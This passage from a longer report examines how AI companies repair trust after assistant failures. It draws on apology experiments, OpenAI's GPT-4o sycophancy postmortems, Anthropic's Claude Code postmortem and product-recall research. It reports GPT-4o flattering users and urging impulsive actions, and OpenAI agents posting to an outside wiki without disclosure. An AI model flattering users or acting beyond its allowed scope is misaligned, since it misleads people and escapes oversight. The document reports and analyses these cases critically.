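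Promises are especially risky when a fault may return. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In one, a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, the robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure. The results are compatible if a promise raises expectations, so that people trust the robot more at first but lose more trust when it fails again.

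In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether repeating the same fault affects trust differently from varying it. Each of the 54 participants assembled puzzles with a robot that failed three times. For some, the robot repeated one kind of failure, such as freezing, and for others it failed in a different way each time. Trust fell less when the failure was the same, perhaps because people could learn to expect it. Participants also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged that something had gone wrong, even if it could not say what.

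The robot's case is poor evidence that a second episode of flattery is fairly harmless, because the robot's failures were visible and hurt nobody, and it had not promised to stop. A company that has publicly promised to prevent sycophancy is closer to the broken-promise case. So is any company whose assistant fails in public more than once, as xAI's Grok did in 2025.

### Apologies from chatbots

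The closest experiment to this subject tested which apologies people prefer from language-model assistants. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice noticed. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and a correction, the explanatory one added a cause for the mistake, and the empathic one described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

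People generally preferred explanations, but their preference depended on the chatbot's mistake. When it suggested teaching or nursing to a woman who wanted to be an engineer, they favored an empathic apology. When it invented an academic reference, they had no clear favorite.

The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether they would depend on the chatbot again. Every conversation also ended with a correct answer and Alice satisfied. The researchers excluded flattery because they wanted mistakes that a user could plausibly notice within a single reply. Flattery often doesn't meet that requirement, because the user may not realize that anything is wrong.

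The participants' comments also complicate the question of who should apologize. When asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, about 31% pointed to the people who make or use them, and about 39% said that a chatbot is only code. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who holds that a full apology must come from someone in a position to accept the blame. An assistant can say it is sorry for flattering someone, and probably will if that person complains. But it did not choose its reward signals or approve its own release, so an apology for a personality update has to come from the company.

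### One flattering update, two readings

A company's reply has to address the decision as well as the fault. The most relevant experiment is in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025). Participants carried out a simulated military mission with a human or robot partner who led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the harm as an error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice repaired only their view of its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was human or robotic.

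The bakery owner from the earlier example could read her assistant's flattery in either way. Suppose she decides that this was a testing mistake, because the company wanted honest answers but had no test that would have revealed the flattery. That is mainly a competence violation, and the evidence favors admitting it. The company might write:

> We had no test for flattery, so we missed it, and we are sorry. We have withdrawn the update. We will not release another until it has passed such a test.

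An apology does the company little harm with a user who already accepts that capable people make mistakes. The company also explains to her what was missing and promises to fix that specific problem.

Now suppose she reads that the company chose this version partly because people came back to it more often. She concludes that the assistant flattered her to keep her using the product. She has reason to doubt the company's benevolence and integrity, and the statement above would make things worse, because the company would seem to be blaming a gap in its testing for something it chose.

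If her reading is wrong, the company should deny it and publish the evidence. If she is right, no reply will work well. An apology confirms what she suspected, and a denial would be a lie that internal records could expose. The best available reply is probably a full admission:

> We chose this version partly because people returned to it more often, and we overruled staff who thought it flattered users. That was wrong. Return rates will no longer count when we choose between versions, and the staff who objected can now stop a release.

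The experiment by Kox and colleagues suggests that these words alone would do little to improve her view of the company's motives. The partner in that experiment had also taken the risk for the sake of the mission, which is easier to forgive than taking it for commercial gain. Still, an admission gives her something specific to hold the company to, and makes it less likely that later disclosures will show the company misled her. In the hiring experiment, too, the guilty cheater did better after confessing than after denying it.

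In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was a failure of competence, but the company also chose to overrule its specialists. An apology for only the missing test would have been accurate but incomplete.

Companies have a strong incentive to give the more forgivable explanation for a fault. In the hiring experiment, the faulty tax return was the same in both versions. Only the reason given for it differed, and that determined whether an apology helped. Readers of a company's statement should therefore check whether it explains why someone approved the release as well as why nobody detected the fault.

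There is also less evidence about benevolence than about competence or integrity. In 2022, Esterwood and Robert noted that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence. Their examples included a robot that ignores feedback or acts directly against a person's wishes. Flattery is different because some users will not feel wronged, and may be annoyed with the company for withdrawing the flattering version.

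### From one robot to millions of users

Most of these experiments involved a single short task, a visible mistake and a reply from whoever made it. After a rollback, a company addresses millions of people about its own decision. The few studies of organizations disagree on what it should say. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli et al. note that advice on crisis communication generally favors apology, while experiments between people favor denial when the accusation concerns integrity. They favor denial for companies too.

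*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, another experiment, with 368 participants, had less clear results. It examined how an organization could respond after an ethical failure and called apology a "double-edged sword". People found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, which helped to restore trust, but apologizing also had a negative effect that partly offset this benefit, most likely because an apology confirms who was responsible.

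Even if denial raises trust in a company, that is a poor reason for a guilty company to deny fault, because it would gain trust it does not deserve.

Unlike a job candidate or a robot, an organization can change its own rules. In an article on organizational apologies, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research showing that people find an apology more sincere when it mentions changes in procedure. Kim and colleagues had suggested in 2004 that researchers test such responses, including new rules and oversight committees. A company withdrawing an update would probably gain more from a new rule about who can block a release than from apologizing again.

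A company also cannot tailor its reply to each listener. In the hospital experiment, denial best preserved the trust of people who still had it, but did nothing for those who had lost it. Long explanations tended to do the opposite. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), an experiment on people working with robots, found that those generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies. It also found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, whatever the kind of violation.

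One partial answer is to send everyone a brief notice that describes the fault and the remedy, with a link to a full account. Some readers will learn for the first time that the assistant had been flattering them, and they may trust it less. This is desirable if they had been relying on bad advice.

The experiments probably also overstate how easily good behavior repairs trust. In the money game, participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept the money, which Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge favored recovery. In the firefighting game, players needed the robot to put out some of the fires. By contrast, a user who cancels a subscription doesn't see how the restored assistant behaves and has to rely on the company's statements and other people's reports.

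Users who stay may have trouble recognizing the improvement, and it can restore their trust only if they do. It is easy to tell whether a robot has delivered the medicine, but an honest answer about a business plan can seem merely colder than the flattering one. A company could help by showing users the withdrawn and restored versions' answers to the same question, with a note on what the flattering answer left out.

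The company could also offer compensation. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), participants worked with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust. Compensation was the most effective repair tested, and it increased both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. An AI company could fairly easily refund a month's subscription. That might satisfy someone who had only found the assistant irritating, but it would cover very little of what the bakery owner stands to lose on a five-year lease.

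## Writing a public account of what went wrong

A short notice can tell users that a company has withdrawn an update. Users who want to know why the update went wrong, and whether it could happen again, need a postmortem, a published account of a failure, its causes and the changes that follow. Software engineers already write these after outages. A change in an assistant's manner is harder to write about because users and the company may disagree about whether the assistant got worse, while everyone can see when a service is down.

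No known study has measured how a postmortem affects trust in an assistant. The direct evidence comes from two cases, OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, and from public reactions to them, mostly by programmers and journalists.

### What an account should let readers check

In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, said a company should at least tell users what changed, when it changed, whom it affected, and what will prevent a recurrence. Those facts are enough for someone who only has to cope with the failure. A reader who wants to check the company's explanation also needs to know why its tests missed the fault, what its staff knew before the release, and what it still does not understand.

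Dates let users compare the account with their own records. The bakery owner could check whether the assistant praised her second shop while the faulty version was in service, and then decide whether to distrust that advice. Dates also show how long a company waited to tell anyone after finding a problem.

The company should name the products and versions involved and estimate what share of users had the problem. If it blames a fault that occurs only in a rare kind of session, but people who never have such sessions report the same trouble, there is probably a second fault.

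A good description of the cause gives enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it would produce the behavior users saw. Sometimes outsiders can reproduce the problem, as when a developer who has the exact wording of a faulty instruction adds it to a prompt and measures the difference.

The right remedy depends on why the fault got through testing. A company with no test for flattery should build one, but a company that ran such a test and ignored the result has to change how it makes decisions. What staff knew beforehand helps show whether the failure was a mistake or a choice, and people forgive the two very differently. Outsiders can rarely check this, but once the company puts its account in writing, employees, reporters and courts can contradict it.

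A company that labels its guesses as guesses can correct them later without seeming to have lied. Its promises should be specific enough that someone can check a year later whether it kept them.

### OpenAI's short post and its long one

OpenAI published its first account on April 29, 2025, as the rollback of GPT-4o was finishing. It explained what went wrong in a few sentences, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Much of the rest was about plans, such as letting more users test updates and choose among several default personalities. The only date in the account was "last week", and OpenAI did not mention how it had tested the update or whether anyone had objected to it.

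The phrase "short-term feedback" was too vague to be of much use to readers. It might have meant thumbs ratings, A/B test results or daily return rates, and each would need a different remedy.

Willison called OpenAI's post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that the company had published anything on its news site about a personality bug. Because OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that the fix included removing the instruction to match the user's "vibe", he decided to believe that it did. OpenAI's next post made clear that the system prompt change had been only a stopgap. Willison was well informed and still had to guess, so less informed readers probably guessed less accurately.

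That second post, on May 2, was several times longer. OpenAI dated each step from the start of the release to the rollback, explained how it trains its updates, and described the checks a new version goes through. OpenAI said, for example, that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. So a model that flattered well-meaning users could pass them.

OpenAI also described the fault as more serious in its second post than it had in the first, three days earlier. It had initially called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". It now added that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could be dangerous for people's mental health. It also disclosed that it had released the update even though expert testers had felt something was off.

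The wording showed how sure OpenAI was of each point. The company stated the dates without qualification, but called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Readers could therefore tell that the explanation might change.

The company also admitted that it had failed to announce the update proactively and had put too little information in its release notes. Altman's post on the day of the release had only praised the update, which gave users no idea what to watch for. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

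Willison was "delighted" with OpenAI's second post and compared it to "a good outage postmortem". He also used its details to criticize the company, and concluded that its biggest mistake had been trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. He could not have made that criticism from the first post, which did not mention the testers.

The longer account still contained hardly any numbers. OpenAI did not publish the results of the A/B test, the weights of its reward signals or the number of testers who had objected. Outsiders could find the explanation plausible, but they could not reproduce the failure.

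### What reporters found later

Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their investigation in November 2025, more than six months after the rollback. Three of the findings already described are directly relevant to what OpenAI wrote in May.

| OpenAI's account, May 2025 | What the investigation added |
|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test "liked" the model | They were also more likely to come back to it daily, and the return rate had become an important measure |
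| Hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy | Staff had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Users now had a version with "more balanced responses" | Altman had counted that version among the sycophantic ones |

The first finding is that the version that won the A/B test had increased usage, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A careful reader could have suspected it, because the company had listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures.

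In the second case, both accounts could be literally true, although they seem to contradict each other. The Model Behavior team may have discussed sycophancy in Slack without ever recording it as a formal test result. If so, OpenAI's sentence was accurate but misled readers.

All three findings made OpenAI look worse, which is partly to be expected because reporters look for damaging facts. The investigation also found, in the company's favor, that work on sycophancy tests had begun before the rollback. Still, someone who had praised the May post for its candor would have good reason to wonder what else it left out.

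Facts that come out later probably do more harm to an account that seemed candid than to one that was obviously thin. Nobody had relied much on the first post, but the second persuaded people that they now knew what had happened. A reader who feels misled about one point may stop believing the rest, including the promises. The money game described earlier supports this by analogy, because lies did more lasting damage there than losses alone. An omission is not a lie, but readers may take it for one because they cannot see why a company left something out.

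More may still become public. According to Tech Times, the state attorneys general also subpoenaed records on user retention. Those records could show how much the return rate influenced the decision to release HH.

Outsiders may also reconstruct what a company leaves out of its account. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, in which OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. A day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

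Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out rules for disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, quotes OpenAI's aim of providing evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". That would be a good standard for a postmortem on a personality update. But the first six reports all concerned unreleased models or training runs, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would apply the same rules to a change in ChatGPT's personality. Outsiders would also find such a change harder to uncover, because ChatGPT conversations are private and leave no public edit history.

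### Anthropic's account of three faults

Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026 concerned Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users had complained for weeks that it had become careless and forgetful, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes. Like a company withdrawing a personality update, Anthropic had to explain why a familiar assistant had started to behave differently.

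Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the drop in intelligence and decided to accept it. It reversed the change on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

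The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next message quicker and cheaper to handle. The cache expires after a period without activity, so Anthropic meant to reduce processing by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn, and Claude had less and less record of what it had been doing.

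This mechanism explains the forgetfulness and repetition that users reported. It also explains why people were using up their allowances too quickly, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. After each deletion, the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, so Anthropic's servers had to process much of it again. An explanation that covers two separate symptoms is more convincing than one made to fit a single complaint.

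Anthropic's staff missed the bug partly because of bad luck. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

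Anthropic released the third change, the length limits, on April 16 with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Besides the 100-word limit on final responses, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. Engineers found the 3% drop in performance only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. The drop appeared on one of those tests, for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

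InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both reported that figure as a general 3% drop in quality, although it came from one test. Anthropic had not named the test or given the results of the others, so nobody outside the company could work out the overall effect.

It also gave no figure for the bug's harm, which may have been much larger. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, the head of a cybersecurity firm, measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure and Anthropic's measure different things, so they do not conflict. But without more numbers, readers cannot tell whether the three faults account for the decline users experienced.

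### Why the complaints looked like normal variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March, and the dates of the three faults help explain why the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Two of the faults overlapped from March 26 to April 7, and none was active from April 10 to April 16. Someone who often left sessions idle might have had two very bad weeks, while a colleague who finished each task in one sitting might have noticed only that Claude was thinking less.

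Random variation in Claude's answers added to the confusion. One user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked Claude several times to plan the same small app and reported that the first plan was excellent and some later ones were terrible, although the settings had not changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned another theory, that people had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

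Some of the evidence against Anthropic was also poor. On April 12, a group called BridgeMind announced that Claude's accuracy on its test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reported that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. A company that receives many claims like this can easily start to dismiss the good ones.

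On March 26, the day the bug went out, an Anthropic employee said that the company was tightening limits at peak hours and that about 7% of users would hit limits they would previously have avoided. Anyone whose allowance ran out early that week could easily have blamed the new limits, when the bug may have been the cause.

The best outside evidence came on April 2 from a report that the press attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD. It drew on logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and described Claude shifting from reading files before editing them to editing straight away. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that part of the apparent decline came from an interface change that hid Claude's reasoning without reducing it. He also defended the medium effort setting as "a sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic began to reverse it within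 days.

The symptoms described in the report closely matched the faults that Anthropic later admitted. The postmortem did not confirm everything in the report, however, and Cherny may well have been right about the hidden reasoning. A company that gets such a detailed complaint should probably investigate it, even if some of the analysis is mistaken.

### How users received it

In a discussion of Anthropic's postmortem, one programmer who had found the decline "real and annoying" called the explanation "clear, honest and definitely plausible". Others said it came too late and that they no longer trusted the company.

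Many of the angriest users felt that Anthropic had been "gaslighting" them, making them doubt what they could plainly see. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer quoted by Nolan, said the experience could make people question the quality of their own work. Anthropic had replied to complaints several times, and those replies seem to have caused much of the resentment, though LeadDev blamed the company's silence in its headline.

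*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's position nine days before the postmortem. Cherny said that Anthropic had reduced the default effort because users complained that Claude consumed too much of their allowance, and that it had notified users of the change in a pop-up. This did not satisfy users who missed the pop-up. One wrote on Hacker News that he learned of the change only when the quality of the work "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day as a result.

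The advice to raise the effort setting also did not help with the other two faults. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even though he had set effort to its maximum. The lower default could not explain his experience, but the caching bug might have, if he had left sessions idle.

Anthropic fixed that bug on April 10. The next day, according to VentureBeat, an employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's quality. On April 16, when Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic referred Axios to an early March post about changing the effort setting. None of the replies in these press reports mentioned the bug.

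Anthropic waited 13 days after fixing a bug to publish an explanation, and during that time users were still hearing mainly about settings. The company may have wanted to finish its investigation first, and the employee may have been denying only that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model. Even so, a two-sentence notice on April 10 would have shown users that they had not imagined the problem.

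Jethwa told LeadDev something similar. He praised the postmortem's contents but said that developers most value being told during an incident that the company is looking into it, even before it knows the cause. Kennedy was blunter and called taking a month "crummy".

Readers also checked particular claims against their own experience. Anthropic had called sessions left idle for more than an hour a "corner case", or rare situation. Willison wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and thought he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Several programmers on Hacker News worked the same way. They are not typical users, but Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing the share of sessions the bug affected.

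The company reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23 to compensate them. The reset was worth more to people who had used more of their weekly allowance. One user's recorded usage fell only from 25% to 7%, which he thought was poor compensation for two painful weeks. Another had already moved to a cheaper plan in frustration and wondered whether he would get anything for the time he had lost. Others asked for refunds of the extra usage they had bought.

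Perhaps the most pointed question came from a user who remembered the postmortem Anthropic had published the previous September after similar problems. In it, Anthropic had promised to run quality evaluations in more places, and the user asked why these had not caught the new faults. A company writing a second postmortem has to account for the promises in its first, but Anthropic's April post did not mention them.

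Another commenter pointed out that two of the three changes had been deliberate, so a better code review tool would not have stopped them. This criticism was a little unfair, because Anthropic had also promised broader tests and slower releases. But it was right about the lowered effort, because tests had already shown that quality would fall slightly, and more testing helps only if someone is prepared to act on the results.

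### Candor or reputation management

A sceptic would say these posts exist to protect a company's reputation. OpenAI wrote its longer account after a weekend of ridicule. Anthropic wrote its own after weeks of complaints, and by then both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Each company chose which facts to include and had the incentive described earlier to give the more forgivable explanation.

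Many users believed that Anthropic was running short of computing power and had weakened Claude to conserve it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to cut costs and that "latency" (delay) was "a convenient excuse". The Decoder noted that Anthropic's service for developers had recently been available 98.95% of the time, well below the industry standard of 99.99%.

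Anthropic told Nolan that the faults had "specific technical causes that we documented in full". It acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but has consistently denied degrading its models to cope.

Readers cannot tell from the postmortem whether Anthropic made the changes partly to save computing power for itself. If they had worked as intended, all three changes would have reduced the computing Claude needed, because it would have reasoned, reprocessed and written less. Anthropic presented these savings as benefits to users, who would wait less and use up their allowances more slowly. That may be the full explanation, but a company short of computing power would also have had reason to make these changes, and only Anthropic's internal records could show how much that influenced the decision.

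A company protecting its reputation can still be telling the truth, especially where others could catch it in a lie. In OpenAI's case, reporters did not disprove the dates or the basic mechanism. The disputed claim concerned what testers had flagged before the release, which only insiders could check. As a rule of thumb, readers should give more weight to statements an outsider could disprove than to a company's description of its own motives.

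Anthropic published the exact text of its length limits, which made it easier to check whether it had removed them. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found instructions to be brief still in Claude's system prompt after the company claimed to have removed them. But the published text shows that the phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the wording Anthropic said it had deleted, and they may belong to a different instruction.

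The dates can be tested in the same way. Anthropic wrote that it reversed the lower effort setting on April 7, but VentureBeat found that the public changelog for that day listed business customers and some developers, not individual subscribers. The higher setting applied to everyone by April 23, but some people may have received it later than the postmortem implies.

Both companies also volunteered embarrassing facts. OpenAI revealed that it had overruled its testers, and Anthropic admitted that too few of its staff used the same version of Claude Code as its customers. These admissions gave the public true information and a written record to hold against the companies later. That holds even if, as a cynic could argue, small confessions make the rest of a story more believable.

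### The three accounts compared

The checklist below applies the same seven questions to each post. The answers about the mechanism and the promised changes may be enough for someone deciding whether to keep using an assistant. For someone deciding whether to believe the company, the most important answer is what it knew before the release, where all three accounts are weakest.

| Question | OpenAI, April 29, 2025 | OpenAI, May 2, 2025 | Anthropic, April 23, 2026 |
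|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | "Last week" | Each step from release to rollback, by day | Start and end of each fault, with some doubt about April 7 |
| Whom did it affect? | ChatGPT users in general | The same, with no estimate of how many came to harm | Named products and models, but no share of users |
| What was the mechanism? | Too much weight on "short-term feedback" | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | A detailed account of the bug and the exact text of the length limits |
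| Why did tests miss it? | Not covered | No test for sycophancy, and A/B tests that favored the update | Narrow tests and hidden symptoms, though tests did detect the cost of lower effort |
| What did staff know before release? | Not covered | Testers felt something was off, with no mention of return rates or the Slack channel | Lower effort would slightly reduce quality, with nothing on computing shortages |
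| What remains uncertain? | Not covered | The cause, which OpenAI called an early assessment | Very little, apart from the link between the bug and fast-draining allowances |
| What will change? | Broad aims | Bad behavior can block a release, and OpenAI will announce even subtle updates | Broader tests for every change to the system prompt, and gradual releases for risky changes |

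## What product recalls show about speed, remedies and failed repairs

A postmortem can explain a failure, but finding out whether people came back requires looking at their later behavior. Recalls of contaminated food and dangerous cars leave years of sales and survey records, which marketing researchers have used to follow customers before, during and after a recall. Their findings apply to a rollback only by analogy.

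*Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) reviewed the marketing research on recalls and found that it dealt mostly with cars, food and consumer goods. Nobody had yet combined the results in a meta-analysis, so the findings below come from individual studies whose results sometimes conflict.

### Who went back to a recalled brand

In June 1996, Australian health authorities linked more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning to peanut butter made by Kraft. The contaminated peanuts had gone into Eta, the smaller of the company's two brands. Kraft recalled its main brand as well, as a precaution. Both were off the shelves for 21 weeks while the company improved testing at its factory and at its peanut supplier.

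Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, analyzed weekly sales at a large supermarket chain from more than a year before a recall of Kraft and Eta products to three years after it. In the first four weeks back on sale, Kraft sold 29% less than in the last four weeks before the recall and Eta sold 59% less, though the longer-term averages were quite different.

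| Weekly average | Kraft | Eta | Sanitarium (a rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales before the recall | 10,052 kg | 2,427 kg | 1,780 kg |
| Sales during the recall | None | None | 5,319 kg |
| Sales after the recall | 11,015 kg | 1,967 kg | 2,612 kg |
| Advertising before the recall | A$7,006 | A$3,357 | A$607 |
| Advertising after the recall | A$11,952 | A$2,891 | A$2,448 |

Kraft's sales recovered fully, to about 10% above their level before the recall, but it was also spending 71% more on advertising, and the advertising had become less effective. Van Heerde and colleagues estimated that a lasting 10% increase in Kraft's advertising would have raised its long-run sales by 3.4% before the recall and by only 2.4% afterwards. For Eta, the figure fell from 3.2% to 0.6%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Kraft's customers also seem to have become more sensitive to its price.

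An AI company that counts weekly users after a rollback could make a similar mistake. If it has also been advertising heavily or giving users free months, steady usage may mean only that it is spending more to keep them.

Sales totals do not show which customers returned. In *Weathering product-harm crises*, Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen followed 615 households in Melbourne and Sydney that bought peanut butter through the same recall. In the four years after the brands came back, 49% of the households bought Kraft at least once and 20% bought Eta. These are not return rates, because many of the households had not been buying those brands before the recall. Among households that bought the brands after they came back, the median wait was 196 days for Kraft and 341 days for Eta.

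Households that had been loyal to a brand, or had bought it shortly before the recall, went back to it sooner. The effect of loyalty faded over time, so Cleeren and colleagues advise companies to keep a recall as short as possible. Kraft's advertising brought people back sooner, while Eta's made no detectable difference. During the recall, a rival brand, Sanitarium, told people that it roasted its own peanuts. Advertising by rivals delayed the return to Kraft and probably to Eta too.

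Kraft's loyal customers came back sooner because they had liked the brand before, and they had no way of checking whether the peanuts were safe. Similarly, an assistant's most devoted users would probably be the first to return after a bad update. Their return would help the company, but it would be poor evidence that the update's faults were gone.

### How reputation affects the response

People's existing opinion of a company also affects how they judge its response to a failure. Dawar and Pillutla (2000), in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, tested this with 164 business students, who read newspaper reports of laptops exploding and injuring people. For some students the laptops were made by Compaq, which they generally thought cared about its customers, and for others by Zeos, which had a weaker reputation. The company did one of three things: it apologized, recalled the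 laptops and compensated customers; it announced the defect but did none of these; or it refused to respond.

The students then rated the brand on ten questions about trust, quality and whether they would buy it. The table gives their combined scores, where zero is roughly the average for everyone in the experiment.

| Company's response | Compaq | Zeos |
|---|---|---|
| No exploding laptops (comparison group) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
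| Apology, recall and compensation | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| Announcement only | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| Refusal to respond | 0.43 | −1.20 |

In one experiment, Compaq had no statistically significant loss when it refused to respond, but Zeos lost a great deal even when it did everything right. In a similar experiment with an invented soft drink, a company with a weak reputation lost almost nothing if it apologized and recalled the product. However, that company was not to blame, because shops had been selling old cans that had rusted inside.

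This suggests that the public's reaction is a poor guide to whether a company has responded well. Users who quickly forgive the maker of a popular assistant may be reacting to their existing opinion of the company. A smaller company could publish a better postmortem and get less credit for it.

Customers may also want different information from non-customers. Dawar and Pillutla surveyed 178 coffee buyers in the week that news broke of glass in a leading brand of instant coffee. Among people who bought that brand, those who thought the company had acted responsibly were more likely to say they would buy it again. Among people who bought a rival brand, willingness to buy the affected coffee was related to how dangerous they thought it was. These opinions explained only a small part of what people intended to do, but the difference makes sense, because someone who already uses an assistant has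 to decide whether its maker handled the failure honestly, while someone thinking of trying it mainly wants to know whether it is safe now.

### Whether it pays to act early

*Managing customer satisfaction after a product recall* (Mafael, Raithel and Hock, 2021) summarizes a 2009 study by Chen, Ganesan and Liu, which found that proactive recalls, made before anyone forced the company to act, hurt its value more than reactive ones did. Chen and colleagues suggested that investors took an early recall as a sign that the company expected heavy losses.

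Results like this come from event studies, in which researchers compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with what they would have expected from the wider market. Astvansh and colleagues cite average losses ranging from 0.24% to 17.36%, and one case of a 6.06% gain. A share price also reflects what investors expect a recall to cost, including repairs and lawsuits, so it is at best an indirect measure of whether customers still trust the product.

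The longer-term evidence is more favorable to acting early. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined 280 car industry recalls between 2005 and 2015, using both short-term and long-term measures of shareholder returns. According to the Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, companies did best in the long run when they started the recall voluntarily, made an effort to repair the product and showed commitment to the brand. This is compatible with the findings of Chen and colleagues, who looked at the immediate reaction. A company might well lose money in the first week by acting early and gain from it over several years.

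Managers who worry about the first week have a reason to wait, and carmakers seem to do so. Roddel (2021), writing for the University of Notre Dame, describes research there that found carmakers time their recalls to limit damage to their share price. After one company announces a recall, competitors that have delayed unnecessarily follow with a cluster of their own. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, found that recalling later than competitors was an advantage, though a diminishing one. According to *Before It's Too Late*, which tested a model of these decisions on car industry data, a manufacturer is more likely to consider delaying when it notices the defect early or when publicity would do more harm to its sales.

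AI companies have some of the same incentives, particularly if they are about to sell shares. A company that finds a fault in its assistant before users do could fix it silently, or wait until a competitor's bad news draws attention away. If it announces the fault anyway, that is some evidence of good faith, because it could probably have avoided the bad publicity. But it is weaker evidence than a voluntary car recall, because a rollback requires no spare parts or garages and costs much less.

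### Who does the work of the repair

Mafael and colleagues studied the remedies companies offered in 159 recalls in the United States, involving 60 brands. They matched the recalls with daily surveys of customer satisfaction and followed each brand for 60 days afterward. In about half the recalls, the company offered a full remedy, meaning that it took responsibility for the repair, exchange or refund. IKEA, for example, refunded customers for chests of drawers that could tip over. In the other half, the company offered a partial remedy, which left some of the work to the customer. Black and Decker, for example, sent people a kit to replace a faulty cover on its electric leaf blowers.

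Companies choose their remedies for reasons that could also affect satisfaction, so the researchers compared each company that had offered a full remedy with a similar one that had not. When the risk of injury was low, a full remedy helped weaker brands, but a partial one was enough for strong brands. When the risk was high, a full remedy helped both weak and strong brands recover, but made less difference to brands in the middle. The researchers' explanation is that people expect a lot from a strong brand and feel let down by a repair kit, whereas a weak brand has no goodwill to lose.

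The pattern is complicated, and part of it did not appear when the researchers analyzed the data differently. But the distinction between a company doing the repair and leaving it to the customer is useful for assistants. Telling users to write their own instructions against flattery is like giving customers a repair kit. Anthropic's advice to raise the effort setting in Claude Code also left the repair to users. If the fault could seriously hurt people, the company should fix it for everyone by default.

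Whether the repair reaches people also matters. *The opportunity in product recalls* (Von Schlieben-Troschke and Raithel, 2023) studied 2,784 vehicle recalls across 23 brands in the United States. When a larger share of the recalled vehicles had been repaired, customers became more satisfied with the brand, both immediately and in the long term. The effect was stronger when the company was recalling more vehicles.

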